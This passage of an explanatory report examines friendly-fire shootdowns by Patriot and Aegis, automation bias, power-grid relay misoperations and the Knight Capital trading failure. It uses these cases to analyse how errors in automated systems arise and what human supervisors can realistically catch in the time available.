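The IFF check should still have saved the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used two forms of IFF, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures did not set off a cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any IFF signal during its mission. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

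The battery could also reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. The computer classified the target, but the crew launched the missile. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on identifying false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

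*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) shows how the battery was affected by not having a data link to headquarters. The link would normally have helped the battery get its Mode 1 codes and supplied identifications from other sources, such as radar aircraft, along with information about local threats that could have narrowed the criteria. Without it, the battery had only Mode 4 to identify friendly aircraft. The crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand, but headquarters did not send any over the voice relay. Several safeguards that looked separate had therefore all depended on the same equipment, much like three relays with the same wrong setting.

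The board named eight contributory factors in all. One was the jet's route home, which planners had chosen without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command later recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

American inquiries found that some of the problems were old. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that misclassification was also a known problem. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes mistook one kind of target for another. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem,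 and crews' training did not cover it.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Even a rare error can account for a large share of a system's actions if it has enough chances to occur. In about 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for every missile.

Suppose an air defense system detects 99 percent of missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties. In those 30 days, it would engage:

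- Missiles: 9 × 0.99 ≈ 8.9
- Friendly aircraft: 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1

About a third of its 13 engagements would be against friends. If the enemy fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same number of mistakes would make up less than half of 1 percent of engagements. Statisticians call the frequency of real targets the base rate.

The actual record was somewhat better than in this example. American Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of which (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18. That is one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 sorties. But both rates in the example are assumptions, and the real rates can't be calculated from these totals. Many flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The totals also leave out any friendly aircraft that the computer misclassified but the crew did not fire on.

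The 18 percent figure also combines two labels that deserved different amounts of trust. Patriot crews fired at ten targets that the computer had labeled as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. They fired at one target labeled as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. A single case proves little, but the label was also doubtful because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft and the coalition quickly gained control of the air, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out.

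### What a count of errors makes possible

Eleven engagements are too few to measure an error rate precisely. By a standard statistical method, two errors in 11 are consistent with a long-run rate between 2 and 52 percent.

Utilities have much better data because they must report their misoperations to NERC. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's six regional bodies, defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 operations across North America in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent. By the same kind of calculation as for Patriot, the long-run rate is probably between 5.3 and 5.9 percent. The rate was 6.4 percent in 2020, and NERC found the decrease statistically significant. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard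 Report Q4 2025*, which covers only the western grid, counts 53 misoperations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. The most common causes are still incorrect settings and relays that fail or malfunction.

Most of these errors are failures of security. *NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of reported misoperations. This is partly to be expected when utilities let either of two relays trip a line. A relay also has many more chances to respond to a fault on another line than to one on the line it protects.

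None of these figures can be compared with the 1 percent error rates in the voting example. To calculate comparable rates, NERC would also need to know how often relays correctly did nothing, which nobody reports. The misoperation rate is more like Patriot's two in 11, because both compare errors with actions.

Counting misoperations regularly can show where something has changed. In the region that covers New York, New England and eastern Canada, the misoperation rate rose from 8.3 percent in 2023 to 12.3 percent in 2024. Part of the rise came from a drop in correct operations, probably because better weather and maintenance had reduced the number of faults. With as many operations as in 2023, the rate would still have been 10.9 percent. NERC attributes the additional errors partly to flooding and partly to equipment that misoperated again before its owner had finished fixing it. Generator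 owners also made more errors, and some of the increase reflects only a change in what one company reported.

The count also helps NERC judge how much misoperations matter. In 2024, 60 events on the transmission grid were serious enough to meet its criteria for analysis, and 34 of them involved a misoperation. In 2023, 46 of 70 did. These figures give engineers a reason to look closely at misoperations, though they do not show that the misoperations caused the events. NERC (2026) planned a yearly report for protection engineers that would examine such errors in depth, with the first due by the end of 2026.

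Air defense has no comparable public count. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, as are the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry. Mistaken shootdowns are rare, but the Army could also learn from errors that never lead to a launch. Patriot's radar can track friendly aircraft in peacetime, and the Army could record every one that the computer labels as a missile. If it keeps such a record, it has good reason not to publish all of it, because an enemy could learn which flight paths confuse the system. But without the full record, outsiders have little way to tell before the next war whether a fix has worked.

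### Setting the balance and resetting it

Error rates alone do not determine how cautious a trigger should be, because the two kinds of error can do very different amounts of harm. Acting is worthwhile if:

chance that the danger is real > W ÷ (W + M)

W is the harm from acting wrongly, and M is the harm that acting in time would prevent. On a grid with plenty of spare lines, an unnecessary trip might do 1 unit of harm (W) and a missed fault 19 (M). A relay should then trip whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 20. It can therefore make sense to let either of two relays trip a line, even though this causes more false trips.

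The balance changes if several other lines are out of service on a hot afternoon. An unnecessary trip might now overload the remaining lines and do 19 units of harm, so the relay should trip only if a fault is more likely than not. A utility could respond by requiring both relays to agree before tripping until the other lines return. The relays would then miss more faults, but the reduction in unnecessary trips might justify that.

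For Patriot, a crude count of lives favors firing at apparent ballistic missiles. If a missile would kill 20 soldiers and a mistaken launch would kill a crew of two, firing saves lives on average when the chance that the target is a real missile is above 9 percent. Even in the example where a third of engagements were against friends, that chance was far higher. So high numbers of friendly aircraft do not prove that the crews should have held their fire against every target.

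The case for firing at the Tornado was weaker. A real anti-radiation missile was much less likely than a ballistic one, and it would have threatened mainly the battery itself. The crew also had a third choice, which was to use part of their minute to see whether the flight path changed. Waiting can do harm if the missile is real, but it does less when no people are near the target. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, whose work Brookings describes, suggests accepting a greater risk of losing uncrewed weapons so that they can wait for a clearer identification. Accepting that risk lowers M in the formula, so the system should need stronger evidence before it fires.

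The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operation in 2003 as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. Those attacks did not come, but the settings and training stayed the same while many friendly aircraft were flying. The Air Force later banned firing without its approval, which was the opposite extreme. Each policy suited some conditions and was dangerous in others.

Someone therefore has to notice when conditions have changed enough to reconsider the settings. Under NERC's coordination standard, a 15 percent change in fault current can require a utility to conduct a new study. An air defense command could similarly track the number of friendly flights for each hostile missile and review its criteria whenever that number changed sharply.

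The Army later tied Patriot's mode to the type of target. According to Brookings, the Army's manual allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews can choose either mode but typically use automatic. This rule protects a friendly aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft. It would not have covered the Tornado, which the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

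## What a human supervisor can do in the time available

The Army's rule that a person must approve Patriot fire against aircraft assumes that this person can tell when the computer is wrong. Letting an operator stop an automatic gun rests on the same assumption. For a veto to work, the person needs five things:

- Time to notice the problem, judge it and act before the harm is done.
- Independent information, meaning evidence from somewhere other than the source they are checking. An operator who sees only the label "missile" has no way to find out that the label is wrong.
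- Skill, including knowledge of the mistakes the system tends to make.
- Authority to refuse, and confidence that others will accept the refusal.
- A working way to stop the action.

The veto can fail if any one of these five conditions is missing. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 percent of the time. The same conditions apply when a person is in the loop, because approval offers no protection if the person giving it had no real chance of spotting a mistake.

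### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis data tapes survived, so the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the sensors recorded with what the crew reported.

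The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. Just over seven minutes later, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. He had known about the contact for roughly four minutes, and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

The first serious error was an IFF misreading. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but an operator briefly received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. His equipment picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as a contact moved. It was probably still set to the area around the airport, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor then looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) attributes this partly to the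 dark room, a time zone difference and the flight's late departure.

By the end, the captain's picture of the aircraft differed from the recorded data in almost every important way:

| | What the sensors recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending quickly |
| IFF | A civilian code, plus one brief military reply | The code of an Iranian F-14 |
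| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway | Off its route and moving into position to attack |

Aegis had the correct altitude but showed it only as a number on individual consoles. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not display altitude in real time. A petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air defense adviser had the same reading in front of him but passed on the false report without checking, because, he testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

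Rogers's superior had agreed that he could engage at 20 miles, and his adviser asked him to, but Rogers waited because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending, and then turned the firing key himself. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so people judged what the aircraft was and decided to fire.

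Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides had noticed the steady climb and the absence of fighter radar signals, and concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the Vincennes's crew knew more than he did and kept his conclusion to himself, so Rogers never received the independent information he needed.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the correct altitude would probably not have changed the decision. He reasoned that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that this one had taken off from a military airfield during a battle and ignored repeated radio warnings. General George Crist, who led U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal."

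The radio warnings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the ship sent none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. Captain Rogers had also created some of the time pressure himself by pursuing the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Some officers on other ships believed his aggressiveness had created the emergency. The investigation nevertheless concluded that he had acted prudently given what he knew, and the Navy disciplined nobody. The defense secretary promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

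### Overloaded people or badly designed software

Work attributes the shootdown to overload. The commanders were dealing with gunboats and a supposed air attack beside a commercial airway. He thinks better automation for combining and processing the data might have prevented the shootdown.

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding looks further back, to how the Navy bought the software. In the mid-1970s, a systems engineer named Matt Jaffe urged RCA, the company developing Aegis, to add an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind. RCA left it out, so during a battle operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments in their heads or on paper.

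Ding argues that the development process made such problems hard to fix. The company sent the Navy a long specification, and the two met about it only once, for a few hours. Sailors could test the system only near the end, when changes were expensive. The tests were also too easy because, according to government auditors, crews could guess the direction, timing and type of each simulated threat. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, much like the feature Jaffe had asked for more than a decade earlier.

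The two explanations overlap, since an altitude indicator is a small piece of automation that reduces workload. But a later reconstruction of the false altitude reports raises a problem for Work's remedy. Aegis gave each contact a track number. The Vincennes and the Sides had assigned the airliner different numbers, and when the computer matched the two contacts, it kept the number from the Sides. It then gave the Vincennes's number to an American jet descending toward a distant aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, he was told that the contact was descending at 450 knots, but that report described the jet.

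If this account is right, software meant to combine data from two ships helped cause the confusion, and the crew got no alert that the number had changed. Investigators at the time thought instead that stress had led the petty officer to see what he expected to see. Others have suggested that he read the shrinking distance as a falling altitude. Under all three explanations there is still a case for better displays, but more automation would help only if operators could see what it had changed.

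It is also unclear whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner. Flight 655 was flying at 380 knots (about 195 meters per second) and 13,500 feet, too slow and much too high to meet the hypothetical missile rule described earlier. But a rule written to stop an attacking F-14 might well have covered it, especially if the rule relied on the same mistaken IFF reading.

### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It was late on December 21, 2024, Greenwich time, and the cruiser was defending the carrier in the Red Sea against Houthi drones and missiles. The first jet's crew of two ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according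 to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation.

The Gettysburg's crew mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and their equipment gave them little help in catching the error. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and that a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The ship labeled the jets first as unknown and then as anti-ship missiles.

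Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." At about the same time, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed enemy missile was displaying as friendly. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so even a quick order might have come too late for the second jet, but the delay left other aircraft in danger.

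The captain decided to fire, and investigators judged that decision "neither responsible nor prudent." They accepted that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it, but held that he could have understood and reduced the underlying problems beforehand. The Navy relieved him the following month. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

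The five conditions were missing to different degrees on the two ships:

| | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four minutes of warning, and under one for the final decision | About one minute between launches |
| Independent information | Available on the consoles and aboard the Sides, but not used | IFF and data links failing without the watch crew's knowledge |
| Skill | An inexperienced officer in a key air defense post | Little recent practice with the carrier's group |
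| Authority | The captain could refuse, and did at 20 miles | The captain could refuse, but few people challenged him |
| A way to stop | The ship could not fire until he turned the key | Cease-fire calls went unheard or ignored |

The false information was easier to correct on the Vincennes, where a glance at a console would have exposed the wrong altitude. On the Gettysburg, even a careful operator could have checked the IFF display and become more confident in the wrong answer. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem extended beyond cruisers. According to TWZ, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg shootdown.

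### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, which many readers took to mean missiles fired from the ground. A 2026 TWZ article relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles while drones were entering the country's airspace. The Journal cited three unnamed people familiar with early accounts of the incident.

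No final findings appear to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still cites only the March statement. If the newspaper's account is correct, a person in a cockpit made the same mistake three times. An American F-16 pilot also had to eject on December 4 after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment calls "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Any comparison of automatic fire with human decisions has to include human errors like these.

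### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Vincennes is a poor example, because the crew trusted spoken reports over a correct machine reading. The Gettysburg is a better one, since investigators found a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. We can't tell from accidents how common the tendency is, because nobody investigates cases where an operator trusted a machine and it was right.

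Experiments can test how well people catch a machine's errors by making it wrong on purpose. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people matched friendly units with enemy targets. Reliable advice made them faster, but their accuracy fell when the advice was wrong. With the more reliable version of the system, accuracy fell further if the computer recommended a decision than if it only organized the information. People may stop checking a system that is usually right, which makes its rare errors harder to catch.

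*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments from several fields. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once a system moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. Phalanx chooses an action even in manual mode, when it displays "recommend fire."

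Supervisors can also oversee only a limited number of systems at once. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 U.S. Navy personnel to redirect missiles in flight toward new targets in a simulation. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. Because the missiles flew themselves, the limit was the operators' attention.

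Knowing something about AI does not reliably keep people from relying on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it. The tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

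Recent medical studies suggest that the problem persists with newer AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73 percent, while the other half scored 85 percent. All the doctors had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they had far longer to think than a missile crew does. Approving an AI agent's requests one after another may encourage the same habit.

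Skill can fade too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. This was not a randomized trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The result is still a warning for any plan that relies on people to take over when automation fails, because they may get little practice before then.

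### Hawley on vigilance and training

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army asked Hawley to study its Patriot crews. The study's name, the Patriot Vigilance Project, suggested that the operators had not been alert enough. Hawley's team extended the review to 20 years of Patriot's history and warned against blaming the operators too much. Earlier decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders had left the crews with a job that people do badly.

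The supervisor's job is to watch a system that nearly always works and step in during the few seconds when it doesn't. Hawley recounts that the general in charge of the Army's air defense school described the job as almost a full day of boredom followed by a minute of panic, and asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. Telling them to pay attention is a weak answer, because hours of uneventful watching wear down attention even in people who are trying hard.

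Hawley puts more weight on what crews know. Patriot training had relied on rote drills, in which soldiers learned to carry out a sequence quickly. Such drills prepare a crew for attacks that look like the exercise, but do little to help it recognize that the usual sequence is wrong when the computer has misclassified a friendly jet as a missile. Hawley rejects the idea that automation lets an army train its operators less, because the machine handles the easy cases and the cases left to people require a good understanding of both air combat and the machine's weaknesses.

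Training cannot make up for every design fault. *Machine Failing* quotes Hawley describing an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. His tests had found the problem, but the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

### Has human control become nominal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) cataloged the automatic features of 28 air defense systems from around the world and examined four systems involved in mistaken shootdowns, including those of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries. They conclude that in some situations human control has become "effectively meaningless." Operators have moved from actively controlling a weapon to passively supervising it, in a role that is small but "impossibly complex." The machines work too fast, and do too much, for operators to deliberate over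 a particular target.

Bode and Watts also argue that, over decades, governments have come to accept a reduced human role as normal without ever openly deciding to. At least 89 militaries use air defense systems, and each new automatic feature is a modest step from the one before. Diplomats may then negotiate a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" when existing practice has already made the phrase empty.

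They propose three legal requirements besides the ability to abort an attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's conclusions. These correspond roughly to skill and independent information in the list of five. The Gettysburg's crew would have failed the first two, because they did not know that their IFF was faulty or that friendly jets were still in the air.

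The evidence supports part of their conclusion. The catalog shows how widespread automatic features are, but the argument that human control is meaningless rests mainly on accidents, which leave out the occasions when an operator stopped a mistaken attack. The Vincennes also fits the argument poorly, because its captain had real control and had already used it once to hold fire. The argument is most convincing for systems like Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode, where an operator may have only seconds and no information beyond what the computer supplies.

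### Control through earlier decisions

Work replies that people can remain in control without supervising each step. In his view, a commander who deliberately starts a lawful attack, within set limits of target, place and time, has exercised the judgment that matters, and the weapon may then finish the attack by itself. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of armored vehicles. Each warhead finds its own target within seconds, so requiring a person to approve each strike would take 40 operators. He adds that such a requirement could push commanders toward unguided weapons, which would kill more bystanders.

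The same reasoning applies to a ship's defenses. An officer who decides in the afternoon whether to allow automatic fire that night has hours instead of seconds, and can consult flight plans, maintenance reports and other commanders. Carey proposes mapping the battlefield in advance for the same reason. An earlier decision can therefore meet all five conditions even when a last-second veto meets none.

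The decision to authorize a weapon in advance cannot take account of the particular aircraft that later appears, so Bode and Watts insist on control at the moment of use. Work's principles require the person who authorizes a weapon to know how it is likely to perform in the expected conditions, including whether civilians may be present. They also require commanders to act if they learn that it is not performing as it should.

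The Gettysburg's commanders had weeks to meet that standard. They could have stopped relying on the ship's IFF, or required a radio check with the carrier before anyone fired near its landing pattern. But the failures were not properly reported up the chain of command, and the strike group did little about the ones it knew of. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from worn equipment and limited practice. He added that an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning and better support for the ships.

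## Knowing which mode is active

The Gettysburg's crew did not know that some of their equipment had stopped working. People can also misjudge what working equipment will do in its current settings, which engineers call mode confusion. The captain of USS Stark told reporters that his gun was in manual mode when the missiles came, but investigators found that it was in standby, so it had less authority than he thought. The opposite mistake is to think that a machine is waiting for an order when it already has permission to act.

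### The F/A-18 shootdown

After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in March 2003, commanders wanted a "second look" before any battery fired again. According to Hawley, the commanders had the batteries put their launchers in standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

This arrangement failed less than two weeks after the Tornado shootdown. The sequence below combines Hawley's account with U.S. Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

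1. On April 2, 2003, two U.S. Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.
2. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command center, which began tracking it as one.
3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target.
4. The two reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real.
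5. The tactical director at the command center gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready."
6. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.
7. Two interceptors flew toward the jets. One of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, tried to evade them, but they destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds and killed him.

According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

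The official summary could also mean that the director intended to fire. It describes the command center's staff as needing to launch an interceptor quickly, and the Post reports that the center ordered the launch. But the sentence that NBC quotes says only that the center ordered the battery "to launch status," which fits Hawley's version. It adds that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, without explaining how. If the director did mean to fire, the second look took place and repeated the mistake; otherwise, his order prevented the second look. Hawley studied the inquiry reports and interviewed people who knew the system, so his account deserves weight, but the public record does not establish what the director intended.

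The sources also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command found that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. In his 2017 account, Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says there was no missile. This type of interceptor uses its own seeker as it nears the target, and he believes it found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. If interference produced false tracks at both batteries, their agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed.

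An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### How "ready" came to mean "fire"

The effect of making a launcher ready depended on the battery's mode:

| Battery's mode | Launchers | What happens when the computer reports a missile |
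|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator's approval |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch until a launcher is ready |
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

An automatic launch required automatic mode, a track that the computer labeled as a missile, and a ready launcher. Whichever condition was met last triggered the launch. While crews kept their launchers ready, this was usually the appearance of a missile track. Once they kept the launchers in standby, a track alone could no longer trigger a launch, which now began only when a person ordered a launcher to be made ready.

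This was a real safeguard, since a false track could no longer cause a launch without a person's order. But that order was a word people normally use for preparation, so the director could approve a launch without realizing it. He was at battalion headquarters, while the setting that turned his order into approval to launch was at the batteries.

Commanders could also have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode. The "ready" order would then only have prepared the batteries to fire, and an operator would still have had to approve the launch. But this would have taken time that crews often lack against ballistic missiles. Commanders could have avoided the delay by keeping automatic mode and giving the order a name like "release to fire," so that nobody could mistake it for a preparation.

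The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's labels. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a function that Knight Capital had stopped using nine years earlier began buying and selling shares. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

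Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept sending child orders until a counter showed that the parent order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep buying even after it had filled a customer's order for 1,000 shares.

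In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. To mark orders for that program, Knight's programmers reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on Power Peg. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, where "yes" still switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

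When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server received some of the flagged orders. Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

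Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing a recent change is a natural response to a software failure, but those servers had Power Peg too, and the flagged orders that were still arriving now started it there as well.

Several of Knight's existing controls might have limited the damage:

| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
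|---|---|
| 97 automatic e-mails, starting at 8:01 a.m., with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders |
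| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy |

Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening, but the account held shares from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the growth came from. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

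Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would not have required any information about Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

### The market access rule and kill switches

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Its market access rule, from November 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block:

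- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates.

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Most of the rule had applied to Knight for a year when the accident happened. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, without admitting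 or denying the findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls.

A kill switch stops a firm, or one of its systems, from sending more orders, while a trading halt stops everyone from trading a stock. Staff can operate a kill switch by hand, or software can trigger it at a limit. The rule's capital limit works much like an automatic kill switch, since a broker has to stop sending orders when it reaches the limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router. One lesson in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary of the case by the law firm WilmerHale, is that brokers need controls to halt a system that is behaving abnormally.

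People can use a kill switch before they understand the problem, which is its main advantage. Knight's technicians tried to find the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. They needed to know about the flag to repair the router, but they could have disconnected it without knowing. The SEC faulted Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

A kill switch also stops legitimate orders, so a limit that is too low will interrupt customers' trading on busy days. It cannot undo trades, so if someone had disconnected Knight's router after ten minutes, the firm would still have owned whatever it had bought by then.

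### Two accidents with Phalanx

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff as a decoy. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a sleeping cabin, but nobody was hurt.

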